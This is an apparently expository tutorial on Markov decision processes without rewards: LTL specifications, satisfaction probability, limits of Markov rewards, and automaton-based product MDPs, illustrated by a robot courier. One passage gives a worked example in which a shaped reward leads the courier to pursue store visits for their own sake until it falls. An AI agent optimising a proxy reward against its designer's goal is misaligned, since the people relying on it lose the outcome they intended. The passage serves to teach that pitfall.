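# Markov decision processes without a reward function: planning and learning from specifications

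## What a Markov decision process contains, with and without a reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world where outcomes are partly random. At each step the agent is in some state, picks one of the actions available there, and moves at random to a next state. The word "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, not on anything earlier. MDPs are the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how to act from experience, and are also common in robotics and in checking communication protocols.

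In reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process usually includes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step and so determines the agent's goal. Some goals are easier to state as a condition that a complete sequence of events either meets or doesn't, such as "fetch the parcel, bring it home and never fall down the stairs". The model then doesn't need a reward function, and the agent tries to meet the condition with the highest possible probability.

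### The courier example

Take a robot courier that can be in three places: at home, at a store, or at the bottom of a stairwell.

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Home | wait | stays at home |
| Home | short | store 0.8, stairwell 0.2 |
| Home | long | home 0.5, store 0.45, stairwell 0.05 |
| Store | back | home (probability 1) |
| Stairwell | stay | stays in the stairwell for ever |

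The robot starts at home and must collect a parcel at the store and bring it back without ever falling. It can take a quick route past the stairs or a longer, safer one, but when it tries the longer route, half the time it is still at home at the end of the step.

In symbols, the model has a set of states S, a set of actions A (only some available in each state), a transition function P, and an initial state s₀. P(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s, so P(home, short, store) = 0.8. For each action available in s, these probabilities add up to 1 over all s′. Some definitions replace s₀ with a probability distribution over starting states, which changes little.

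A *run* is an infinite sequence of states and actions, such as home, short, store, back, home, wait, home, wait, and so on. Every state, including the stairwell, must have at least one action so that runs can continue forever.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Either kind may also randomise. Terminology varies between fields. The tutorial *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, uses the term "adversaries" and lists strategies, schedulers and policies as synonyms. The meaning of "Markovian" also varies. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021), a Markovian policy is a memoryless one. In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning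 in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026), a Markovian policy may depend on time as well as the state, and memoryless policies are called "stationary".

Once the policy is fixed, every finite beginning of a run has a definite probability, which one finds by multiplying along the way. Suppose the robot takes the long route until it reaches the store, goes back, and then waits at home for ever. The probability that it fails once, succeeds on the second try and returns is 0.5 × 0.45 × 1 = 0.225. A single infinite run may well have probability zero: the run in which the long route leaves the robot at home every time has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × …, which shrinks to nothing. So the theory assigns probabilities to sets of runs, building them up from the sets that share a finite beginning. The set of runs in which this robot succeeds has probability

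0.45 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5² × 0.45 + … = 0.45 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9.

This number is the policy's *satisfaction probability* for the task. A robot that takes the short route once, returns and then waits forever scores 0.8.

Both policies depend on history. The robot leaves home before the trip but stays there afterwards, although the state is "home" both times and doesn't record whether the robot has collected the parcel. A memoryless policy has to treat the two situations alike. If it gives the robot any positive probability of leaving home, the robot will leave again after each return, with at least a 5% chance of a fall each time, so it eventually falls with probability 1. If the robot never leaves, it never collects the parcel. Every memoryless policy, including randomised ones, therefore scores exactly 0 on this task. Yang and colleagues note that the best policy for a goal of this kind is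 in general not memoryless, whereas a memoryless policy is enough for discounted rewards.

### A reward or a set of labels

A reward function R gives a real number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. To compare whole runs, one adds the rewards up, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum is the *discounted return*:

R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

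Suppose the courier earns 1 whenever it is at the store and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. If it visits the store once, at step 1, and then stays at home, the return is 0.9. If the visit happens at step 3 instead, the return is 0.9³ = 0.729. The agent aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all the runs its policy can produce.

A state's *label* is the set of basic facts, or atomic propositions, that are true in it. The courier example uses three: h for "at home", g for "at the store" and x for "in the stairwell". A labelling function L assigns each state its label, so L(home) = {h}. Each state here has exactly one fact, but a state may have several or none. The labels along a run form its *trace*; the trace of a successful short trip begins {h}, {g}, {h}, {h}. Because goals refer to labels and not to states, someone could add a second staircase, also labelled x,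 without changing the statement of the task.

The two versions of the model then look like this:

| | MDP with a reward | Reward-free MDP with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tuple | (S, A, P, s₀, R, γ) | (S, A, P, s₀, AP, L) |
| How the world works | S, A, P, s₀ | S, A, P, s₀ |
| What is added | R: a number for each state and action; γ: the discount factor | AP: the atomic propositions; L: the set of true propositions in each state |
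| Where the goal is | inside the model, in R | outside the model, in a specification φ |
| What the agent maximises | expected discounted return | probability that the run satisfies φ |

Unlike rewards, the labels in the fourth row describe what is true in a state without marking the state as good or bad. For example, x holds in the stairwell, but that doesn't make the stairwell bad, and a different specification could require the robot to go there.

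Authors differ on whether the reward function is part of the basic model. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) starts from the four shared components and adds a reward function only as an optional extension. Forejt and colleagues likewise define the labelled model first and treat rewards as a separate structure for quantities such as power consumption or the number of lost requests. Authors closer to reinforcement learning tend to include the reward from the start. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow specifications, starts with the usual tuple, including R and γ, then adds a labelling function and defines the best policy by its probability of satisfying the specification. An MDP called "labeled" may still have a reward function, as in *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026).

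### Writing the task down

Specifications need a precise language, and the usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. An LTL formula combines atomic propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators that refer to time. Four of these are enough here:

- **F** ("eventually"): F g means that the robot is at the store now or at some later step.
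- **G** ("always"): G ¬x means that the robot is not in the stairwell now and never will be.
- **X** ("next"): X g means that the robot is at the store one step from now.
- **U** ("until"): ¬x U g means that the robot reaches the store at some point and stays out of the stairwell until then.

U and X are the basic temporal operators. φ U ψ holds at step t if ψ holds at some step i ≥ t and φ holds at every step from t up to, but not including, i. F ψ is shorthand for "true U ψ", and G ψ is shorthand for ¬F ¬ψ, since ψ always holds if ¬ψ never does. A run satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0 of its trace.

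The courier's task is

G ¬x ∧ F(g ∧ F h).

The robot satisfies this formula if it is never in the stairwell and at some point is at the store and later gets home. The simpler formula G ¬x ∧ F g ∧ F h doesn't require a return from the store. The robot starts at home, so F h is already true at step 0, and a robot that walked to the store and stayed there would satisfy the formula. (The courier's store has no action for staying, but the formula shouldn't rely on that.) Putting F h inside the brackets makes the return come after the visit.

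The order of the operators also matters. Yang and colleagues write the classic task of swinging up a pendulum as F G up, which means that the pendulum eventually stays up forever. G F up would only require it to be up infinitely often, with any number of falls in between.

### When is a specification settled?

An observer can sometimes tell whether a run satisfies a formula without watching all of it. For X g, the first two states are enough. Yang and colleagues use the term "finitary" for formulas like this one, where a fixed number of steps is always enough.

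F g has no such fixed number. Once the robot reaches the store, the formula stays true, but if the robot has not got there after a million steps, it still might. Xuan and Wang use the standard name *co-safe* for specifications whose satisfaction always shows in some finite beginning of the run, and one of their examples is "visit region A, then region B". G ¬x is the opposite case, a *safety* specification. One fall violates it, but no finite stretch without a fall proves that none will come. G F g requires visits to the store infinitely often, so no finite beginning of a trace settles whether it holds.

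The courier's task combines a safety part (G ¬x) with a co-safe part (F(g ∧ F h)). *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) uses exactly this combination, known as the "obligation" class. A fall means the task has permanently failed, but a delivery alone doesn't guarantee success, since the robot could set out again and fall on the next trip. The policy of waiting at home guarantees success after the delivery, but an observer who sees only the trace doesn't know the policy.

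The distinction has practical weight, because someone who learns from experience only ever sees finite beginnings of runs.

### Where the reward-free tuple comes from

The model without a reward is older than its use in robotics. It comes from probabilistic verification, the branch of computer science that checks whether programs with random steps behave correctly. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) studies "concurrent Markov chains", a model taken from Moshe Vardi's work ten years earlier. In some states chance picks the next transition, and in others a scheduler does, possibly based on the history. A function gives the propositions true in each state. These are nearly all the parts of a labelled MDP. The scheduler represents the unpredictable order in which parallel processes take their turns, so it has no reward to maximize. A program counts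 as correct only if it satisfies its formula with probability 1 under every possible scheduler.

Robot planning uses the same mathematics as verification, but the robot now makes the choices, so the aim is to find the best policy, whereas a verifier must consider the worst. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) does this for arbitrary LTL formulas, with methods adapted from verification. In one of its motivating examples, which is close to the courier, a robot picks up and delivers items among the rooms of a building. Its movements are imprecise, and an item may not be there when it arrives. The paper's MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities, an initial distribution, propositions and labels, but no reward.

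Later authors rarely discuss the omission at length. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) infer formulas from observed behaviour and write, "Since reward functions are not important to this problem, we omit them." Shah and colleagues, who plan when the right formula is uncertain, describe the robot's environment as an "MDP sans the reward function". They leave the reward out of the environment only, and then build one from the formulas so that ordinary learning algorithms can run on the result.

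### The other meaning of "reward-free"

The same phrase has a second use in reinforcement learning, and a search for it will mostly turn up that one. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced *reward-free exploration*, in which the agent first explores without any reward. It then receives one or more reward functions and has to compute good policies for them from the data it has already collected. The reward still defines the task, even though it arrives after exploration. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward-free Markov Decision Process" in this sense. It trains a model without a task and then specifies each task by a reward function.

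A reward can also exist but be hidden from the learner. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write MDP\R for an MDP without its reward function, but they assume that an expert, such as a skilled driver, is trying to maximise some true reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) uses the term "Markov environment" for a model whose reward someone still has to design.

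The discount factor is a useful clue to which sense an author has in mind. Tu and colleagues, Abbeel and Ng, and the work on Markov environments all drop R from the tuple but keep γ, which is only needed if there will be rewards to discount. Ding and colleagues, Kasenberg and Scheutz, and Xuan and Wang omit both. The clue can fail, since Jin and colleagues use fixed-length episodes and need no discount factor. In that case, the sense depends on whether success is ultimately defined by a reward function supplied later or by a formula that each run satisfies or violates.

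## Why the reward function can be left out

The model does not need a reward function because satisfaction probability is defined without one. A policy determines the probability of every set of runs, and a specification selects one of those sets. The policy's score is the probability of the selected set.

### From a policy to a ranking

Fixing a policy removes every choice from the model, leaving a Markov chain, which is a random process without actions. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses finite histories as the states of this chain, so the policy can depend on everything that has happened so far.

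The probability of a finite beginning s₀a₀s₁a₁…s_t has two factors per step, one from the policy and one from the world:

π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₀, a₀, s₁) · π(a₁ | s₀a₀s₁) · P(s₁, a₁, s₂) · …

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) assigns this number to the *cylinder* of the beginning, the set of all infinite runs that start that way. Complements and countable unions of cylinders give a much larger family, the *measurable* sets, and the probabilities extend to all of them in exactly one way. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) credits this uniqueness to a theorem Ionescu-Tulcea published in 1949.

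A specification corresponds to the set of runs that satisfy it, and for LTL formulas this set is always measurable. The set for F g is a countable union of cylinders, one for each finite beginning that ends at the store. The set for G ¬x is the complement of the set for F x. G F g holds if, for every n, the robot visits the store at some step after n, so its set is a countable intersection of sets like the one for F g. The set for the courier's task is built from such sets with the same operations.

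The satisfaction probability of a policy π is then

J(π) = Pr_π(the set of runs that satisfy φ).

This gives every policy a number, including policies that use history or randomise, so it ranks all of them.

The product uses π, P and s₀, and the set of runs uses the labels and φ, so neither depends on R. Adding a reward for time spent at the store or for falling down the stairs would still leave the courier's long route with a score of 0.9 and its single short trip with 0.8. The specification is necessary, however, because the model alone doesn't rank policies.

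### The jobs a reward does

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) follows Jonathan Sorg in separating two roles of reward. Reward defines the task, and it supplies "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task efficiently. Defining a task includes deciding how much partial success is worth, and specifications do this quite differently from rewards.

The specification fully replaces the reward function in defining the goal. Each run either satisfies the specification or fails, and a policy with a 90% chance of satisfying it is better than one with an 80% chance. A courier that delivers the parcel but falls on a later trip fails, just like one that never left home, and a delivery at step 2 counts the same as one at step 200.

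The specification φ doesn't provide a learning signal at each step. This signal isn't needed when the transition probabilities P are known, because one can compute the best policy directly from P and φ. When they are unknown, designers often build a surrogate reward from the specification.

Using one reward for all these jobs is risky. Rewarding intermediate steps can speed up learning, but it can also lead the agent to pursue those steps for their own sake, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes. Suppose a designer wants the courier to deliver its parcel and gives it a reward of 1 whenever it is at the store, with γ = 0.9. The best policy for this reward sends the robot out again by the long route each time it comes back. This policy has an expected return of about 2.18, but the robot eventually falls with probability 1. The policy that delivers once and then waits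 at home succeeds with probability 0.9, but its expected return is only 0.74.

### Has the reward only changed its name?

The satisfaction probability J(π) is the expected value of a payoff that is 1 if a run satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines the LTL objective this way. Yang and colleagues define an objective as any measurable function from runs to real numbers, which includes both the discounted return and the 0-or-1 payoff. A sceptic could conclude that the reward has only been moved into the formula.

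The sceptic can go further with a construction from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022). Let u(h) be the worth of a finite history h, and let the reward for a new transition t be the change in worth, u(h followed by t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the worth of the history so far, apart from a constant. For the courier, let u be 1 if the robot has delivered the parcel and has not fallen, and 0 otherwise. The robot then receives a reward of 1 when it first gets home from the store, −1 if it falls after that, and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the total over an infinite run is exactly the 0-or-1 payoff.

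The agent does maximise an expected number, even in a "reward-free" problem. But the R in the tuple is narrower than a payoff on whole runs, because R(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. The rewards just described also depend on the past, since going from the store to home gives 1 the first time and 0 the second. No R on the courier's three states can replace them. For any R and any discount factor below 1, at least one optimal policy is memoryless, and every memoryless policy has satisfaction probability 0 on this task.

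For some specifications, even rewards that depend on the whole history are not enough. Suppose some rewards added up to 1 on every run satisfying G F g and to 0 on every other run. Suppose also that the courier happens never to fall. It goes back and forth between home and store until the running total exceeds 2/3, which must happen because going back and forth forever would bring the total to 1. It then waits at home until the total drops below 1/3, which must happen because waiting forever would bring the total to 0. Repeating these two steps gives a run that visits the store infinitely often, and so satisfies G F g, but whose total never converges to 1. Therefore no such rewards exist.

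Discounting can change which policy is preferred, even for simple goals. Under F g, a run that reaches the store counts as 1 however long it takes, but Palasamudram and colleagues point out that a discounted reward for the first arrival at step k is worth γᵏ. With γ = 0.8, one attempt by the short route is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while repeated attempts by the long route are worth 0.36 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.6. The discounted reward therefore favours the short route, although the long one reaches the store with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. More careful constructions avoid such reversals for some specifications, but for others it has been proved that no construction can.

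### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues ask which tasks a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the latest transition, can express. They call an MDP without its reward a "controlled Markov process" and imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task can take three forms:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Each acceptable policy must have a higher expected return from the start state than each unacceptable one. In the strict version, all acceptable policies must also tie for the best return.
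- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice might mark some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.** For example, the robot should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a subgoal in under twenty.

For each form, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward captures. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the result for acceptable policies as if every environment had such a task, but the original theorem shows only that some environment does. An environment with one action per state, for example, has only one policy and therefore no such task.

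Their main counterexample resembles the logical function "exclusive or". In one version of it, a robot moves back and forth between room A and room B whatever it does, and in each room it presses a red or a blue button. Its task is to use a different colour in each room. The acceptable policies are red–blue and blue–red, and the unacceptable ones are red–red and blue–blue. If the robot starts in room A, the return of a policy that presses i in A and j in B is

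V(i, j) = (R(A, i) + γ R(B, j)) / (1 − γ²).

It follows that

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue),

because each side contains the same four rewards. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. No R can therefore express the task, and Abel and colleagues state that changing the discount factor or the transitions doesn't help.

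An LTL formula can express it, provided the labels record which button the robot presses:

(G(A → red) ∧ G(B → blue)) ∨ (G(A → blue) ∧ G(B → red)).

Both acceptable policies satisfy this formula with probability 1, and both unacceptable ones satisfy it with probability 0. Another of the paper's examples, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, can be written as a formula just as easily.

A different counterexample applies to specifications as well as rewards. In it, one policy is acceptable and another is not, but they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same runs with the same probabilities, so they have the same expected reward and the same probability of satisfying any specification.

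Inexpressible tasks occur among randomly generated tasks as well as hand-made ones. The paper's experiments used small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Alice can test her own task. For a set of acceptable policies, the test has four steps:

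1. For each acceptable policy, compute the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with these numbers as weights.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. Use linear programming to look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a return lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible.
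4. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

The fringe is enough because a series of one-state improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one, and the series must pass through the fringe. The test takes polynomial time in the size of its input, but the input may be very large. With twenty states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion deterministic memoryless policies, and an ordering might list them all. A variant that restricts rewards to finitely many values is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method for it is known or expected.

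How much these results count against rewards depends on how a task is defined. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if a task is one deterministic memoryless policy, a Markov reward can always make it optimal. The designer can give a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise, but must already know the policy. They prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies, because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank the policies that training does find.

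### The reward hypothesis and its conditions

In 2004 Richard Sutton formulated the *reward hypothesis*: all "goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly when this holds. They object to defining a goal as a set of policies, because an agent that already has the policy has little left to work out. They start instead from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, and require five axioms:

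- **Completeness:** for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same transition t in front of two options multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

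The first four axioms are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth is new. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary by transition, represents the preferences if and only if all five hold. A version of the proof is also available in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

The courier's task fails only the fifth axiom. As before, u is 1 after a delivery without a fall and 0 otherwise. Option A, waiting at home, is worth 0, and option B, making one short trip and then waiting, is worth 0.8. If the transition "store, back" is put in front of both, the robot has delivered before either option begins, so A is worth 1, while B is still worth 0.8 because of the risk of a fall. A − B goes from −0.8 to 0.2, which would require γ(t) = −0.25.

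Bowling and colleagues show that the "exclusive or" task also violates the fifth axiom. The example with the unreachable state conflicts with their assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce. In the designer's version of their theory, a richer state can fix some violations of the fifth axiom. If the courier's state recorded whether it had collected and delivered the parcel, a Markov reward function could reward it at the right moments. This is a good defence of the hypothesis, since a designer need not keep a state that omits relevant facts. But the extra memory then encodes part of the goal, and someone has to work out from the task what it should contain.

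Bowling and colleagues show that another kind of goal, maximising one reward while keeping a second above a threshold, can violate two of the older axioms, independence and continuity. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum, so it cannot give one reward strict priority over another except in degenerate cases. They also consider goals about what the agent could have done, such as always being able to return to the start. A run doesn't directly show whether the agent could have returned, so an LTL formula would need a label for the states from which a return is possible.

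*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose values can't be compared or measured on a common scale. The same objection applies to satisfaction probability, which also gives every policy a single number. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the axioms settle the hypothesis on its own terms, but questions whether it covers living things, whose ultimate goal is to persist and replicate.

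*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the most radical reply. It proposes eliminating the reward function and using goals, constraints and a model of the world to plan instead. It argues that maximising reward makes agents harder to interpret and restricts the possible solutions. The measure argument shows only that a reward is unnecessary when there is a specification, so it doesn't support eliminating rewards altogether.

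Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective, restricted to memoryless policies, and find that LTL and Markov rewards can each express orderings of policies that the other can't. One reason is that a small change in a policy changes its discounted return only slightly, but can make its probability of satisfying a specification jump. Suppose the courier takes the short route with probability ε whenever it is at home, and otherwise waits. The probability of G ¬x is 1 if ε is 0, but 0 for every positive ε. Conversely, LTL can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because each policy produces a single run that scores either 0 or 1, so at least two must tie. A discounted reward can rank deliveries that take two, four and six steps.

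Abel and Ho describe rewards as a kind of syntax whose meaning lies in the preferences between policies that they represent. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. A satisfaction probability of 0.9, by contrast, means that the robot succeeds nine times out of ten. Abel and Ho see ease of computation as the main advantage of Markov rewards. Dynamic programming finds the best action in a state from the values of the possible next states, without using the history. Using it for the courier's task requires first adding to the state a record of whether the robot has been to the store.

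## Tracking progress with an automaton and a product model

No memoryless policy works for the courier, because the right action at home is "long" before it has the parcel and "wait" after the delivery. A policy that can use the whole history avoids the problem, but there are infinitely many histories, so no finite table can list an action for each.

However, the robot only needs to track whether it has collected the parcel, delivered it or fallen. The rest of the history, such as the number of failed attempts or the length of the trip, doesn't matter.

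Memory can matter even when nothing is random. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once, written (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p). From the same starting place, the car has to drive to the station the first time and stay away afterwards, so it must remember whether it has already been there.

### An automaton for the courier

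An automaton supplies this memory. It has a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀ and a transition function δ, which gives the next state from the current state and the label it has just read. For the courier's task, G ¬x ∧ F(g ∧ F h), four states are enough:

| Automaton state | reads {h} | reads {g} | reads {x} |
|---|---|---|---|
| not collected (initial) | not collected | collected | fallen |
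| collected | delivered | collected | fallen |
| delivered | delivered | delivered | fallen |
| fallen | fallen | fallen | fallen |

Only these three labels occur in the courier's world, but three propositions allow eight labels, and a complete automaton has a transition for each. Any label containing x leads to "fallen". The label {g, h}, which would mark a store that is also the robot's home, leads directly from "not collected" to "delivered", because the formula allows collection and delivery at the same step.

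An automaton also needs an *acceptance condition*, which determines which traces satisfy the formula. Here a trace satisfies the formula if the automaton visits "delivered" infinitely often. This is a *Büchi condition*, which requires the automaton to visit at least one state from a given set infinitely often. The automaton can leave "delivered" only by moving to "fallen", and it can't return from there, so in this example the condition means reaching "delivered" and staying.

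### Rewriting the formula

The four states can also be worked out from the formula by *formula progression*, which rewrites the formula after each label into a formula for the rest of the trace. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, call the rewritten formula "φ after w", where w is the sequence of labels so far. If φ′ stands for φ rewritten after one label, the main rules are:

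- A proposition becomes true if it is in the label, and false otherwise.
- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

The whole trace satisfies the original formula exactly when the rest of the trace satisfies the rewritten one. On a successful short trip, the courier's formula changes like this:

| Label read | Formula for the rest of the trace | Automaton state |
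|---|---|---|
| {h} | G ¬x ∧ F(g ∧ F h) | not collected |
| {g} | G ¬x ∧ (F h ∨ F(g ∧ F h)) | collected |
| {h} | G ¬x | delivered |

If the robot falls at any point, G ¬x becomes false, and so does the whole formula. The second row simplifies to G ¬x ∧ F h, since any trace satisfying F(g ∧ F h) also satisfies F h.

An agent can therefore use the rewritten formula as its memory and never build the full automaton. (Some learning agents use a learned substitute for both the formula and the automaton.) Tools for *synthesis*, which compute a strategy against an unpredictable environment, often work this way when traces are finite. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes building the automaton by progression and exploring it only as needed. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) presents this as a possible way to avoid the worst growth in the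 number of states. On a hard problem, the search may still have to visit most of the states.

On infinite traces, rewriting alone can't always determine whether a formula is satisfied. G F g becomes F g ∧ G F g after a step spent away from the store and G F g again after a visit, so it never becomes "true" or "false". Esparza and colleagues also use the same rule for U and W ("weak until"), although φ W ψ allows ψ never to happen. If a holds forever and b never does, the trace violates a U b and satisfies a W b, but rewriting leaves both formulas unchanged at every step, so an acceptance condition is needed to distinguish them.

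### The product MDP

The *product MDP* runs the world and the automaton side by side. For a reward-free MDP (S, A, P, s₀, AP, L) and a deterministic automaton, Kasenberg and Scheutz define it as follows:

- **States:** all pairs (s, q) of a world state and an automaton state.
- **Actions:** in (s, q), the actions available in s.
- **Initial state:** (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))), so the automaton has already read the first label.
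- **Transitions:** P×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The acceptance condition carries over from the automaton and applies to the second part of each pair.

Conventions differ on when the automaton reads the first label. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* puts labels on transitions and starts the product in (s₀, q₀), before the automaton has read anything. Combining that starting state with labels on states would skip the first label, so the product would test X g at step 2 instead of step 1.

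The courier's product has 3 × 4 = 12 states, but the robot can reach only five of them:

| Product state | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| (home, not collected) | wait | stays there |
| (home, not collected) | short | (store, collected) 0.8, (stairwell, fallen) 0.2 |
| (home, not collected) | long | stays there 0.5, (store, collected) 0.45, (stairwell, fallen) 0.05 |
| (store, collected) | back | (home, delivered) |
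| (home, delivered) | wait | stays there |
| (home, delivered) | short | (store, delivered) 0.8, (stairwell, fallen) 0.2 |
| (home, delivered) | long | stays there 0.5, (store, delivered) 0.45, (stairwell, fallen) 0.05 |
| (store, delivered) | back | (home, delivered) |
| (stairwell, fallen) | stay | stays there |

The other seven pairs contradict themselves. The robot can't be in (home, collected), for example, because getting home with the parcel completes the delivery.

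"Home" now appears twice in the product, so a memoryless policy can choose "long" in (home, not collected) and "wait" in (home, delivered). The robot then reaches (home, delivered) and stays there with probability 0.9, as before.

### From the product back to the world

To follow this policy, the robot stores the current automaton state, updates it after each label, and looks up the action for the current pair of MDP state and automaton state. In the original MDP this is a *finite-memory* policy, because it depends on the past only through the automaton state, which has |Q| possible values. The courier's automaton has four states, which fit in two bits.

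The satisfaction probability is also the same in both models. Since the automaton is deterministic, each run in the world has exactly one counterpart in the product, which is the same run with the automaton states added. The policy chooses the same actions in both, and the product takes its transition probabilities from P, so corresponding finite prefixes have the same probability. Corresponding measurable sets of runs therefore do too.

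A run satisfies φ exactly when its counterpart meets the acceptance condition, so for every policy

Pr(the run satisfies φ) = Pr(the product run meets the acceptance condition).

Conversely, any history-dependent policy for the original MDP can also be used in the product, because the history already determines the automaton state. Satisfying a formula becomes a problem of visiting the right states of a larger MDP, and an optimal policy for that problem can be memoryless.

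### Which automaton for which formula

**Finite automata** are the simplest kind. They accept a finite sequence of labels if they are in a final state after reading it. They are enough for co-safe formulas such as F(g ∧ F h), because once the automaton reaches its final state, it can stay there whatever labels come next.

They are also enough for LTLf, which has the same syntax as LTL but applies to finite traces. A formula can mean something different on a finite trace. G ¬x requires only that the robot doesn't fall before the trace ends, so if the trial stops when the robot gets home, we can tell whether it completed the courier's whole task. The meaning of G F g changes more, because on a finite trace it holds exactly when the last state is the store.

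Deterministic Büchi automata can express some formulas that no finite beginning of a trace settles, including G F g and the courier's task. But they can't express every LTL formula, as *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021) notes. One exception is F G h, "eventually the robot stays at home forever". Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the traces that satisfy F G h. If it keeps reading {h}, it must eventually visit an accepting state, because any trace that ends in {h} forever satisfies the formula. If it then reads {g} once and goes back to reading {h}, it must visit an accepting state again for the same reason. Repeating this produces a trace on which the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often, so it accepts the trace, even though the robot keeps leaving home and the trace violates F G h.

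**Deterministic Rabin automata** can express every LTL formula. Their acceptance condition is a list of pairs (Fin₁, Inf₁), …, (Fin_k, Inf_k). A trace satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, the automaton visits the states in Fin only finitely often and some state in Inf infinitely often. An automaton for F G h needs only two states, "at home" and "away", with the single pair Fin = {away} and Inf = {at home}.

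The notation for the pairs is easy to misread because papers use R differently. Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata*, write the pairs as (T, R), where R is the set to visit infinitely often. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* writes them as (A, R), where R is the set to visit only finitely often.

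**Nondeterministic Büchi automata** can also express every LTL formula, usually with fewer states. The same label may allow several transitions, and the automaton accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices visits accepting states infinitely often. This is a problem when future labels are random, because the right choice may depend on them.

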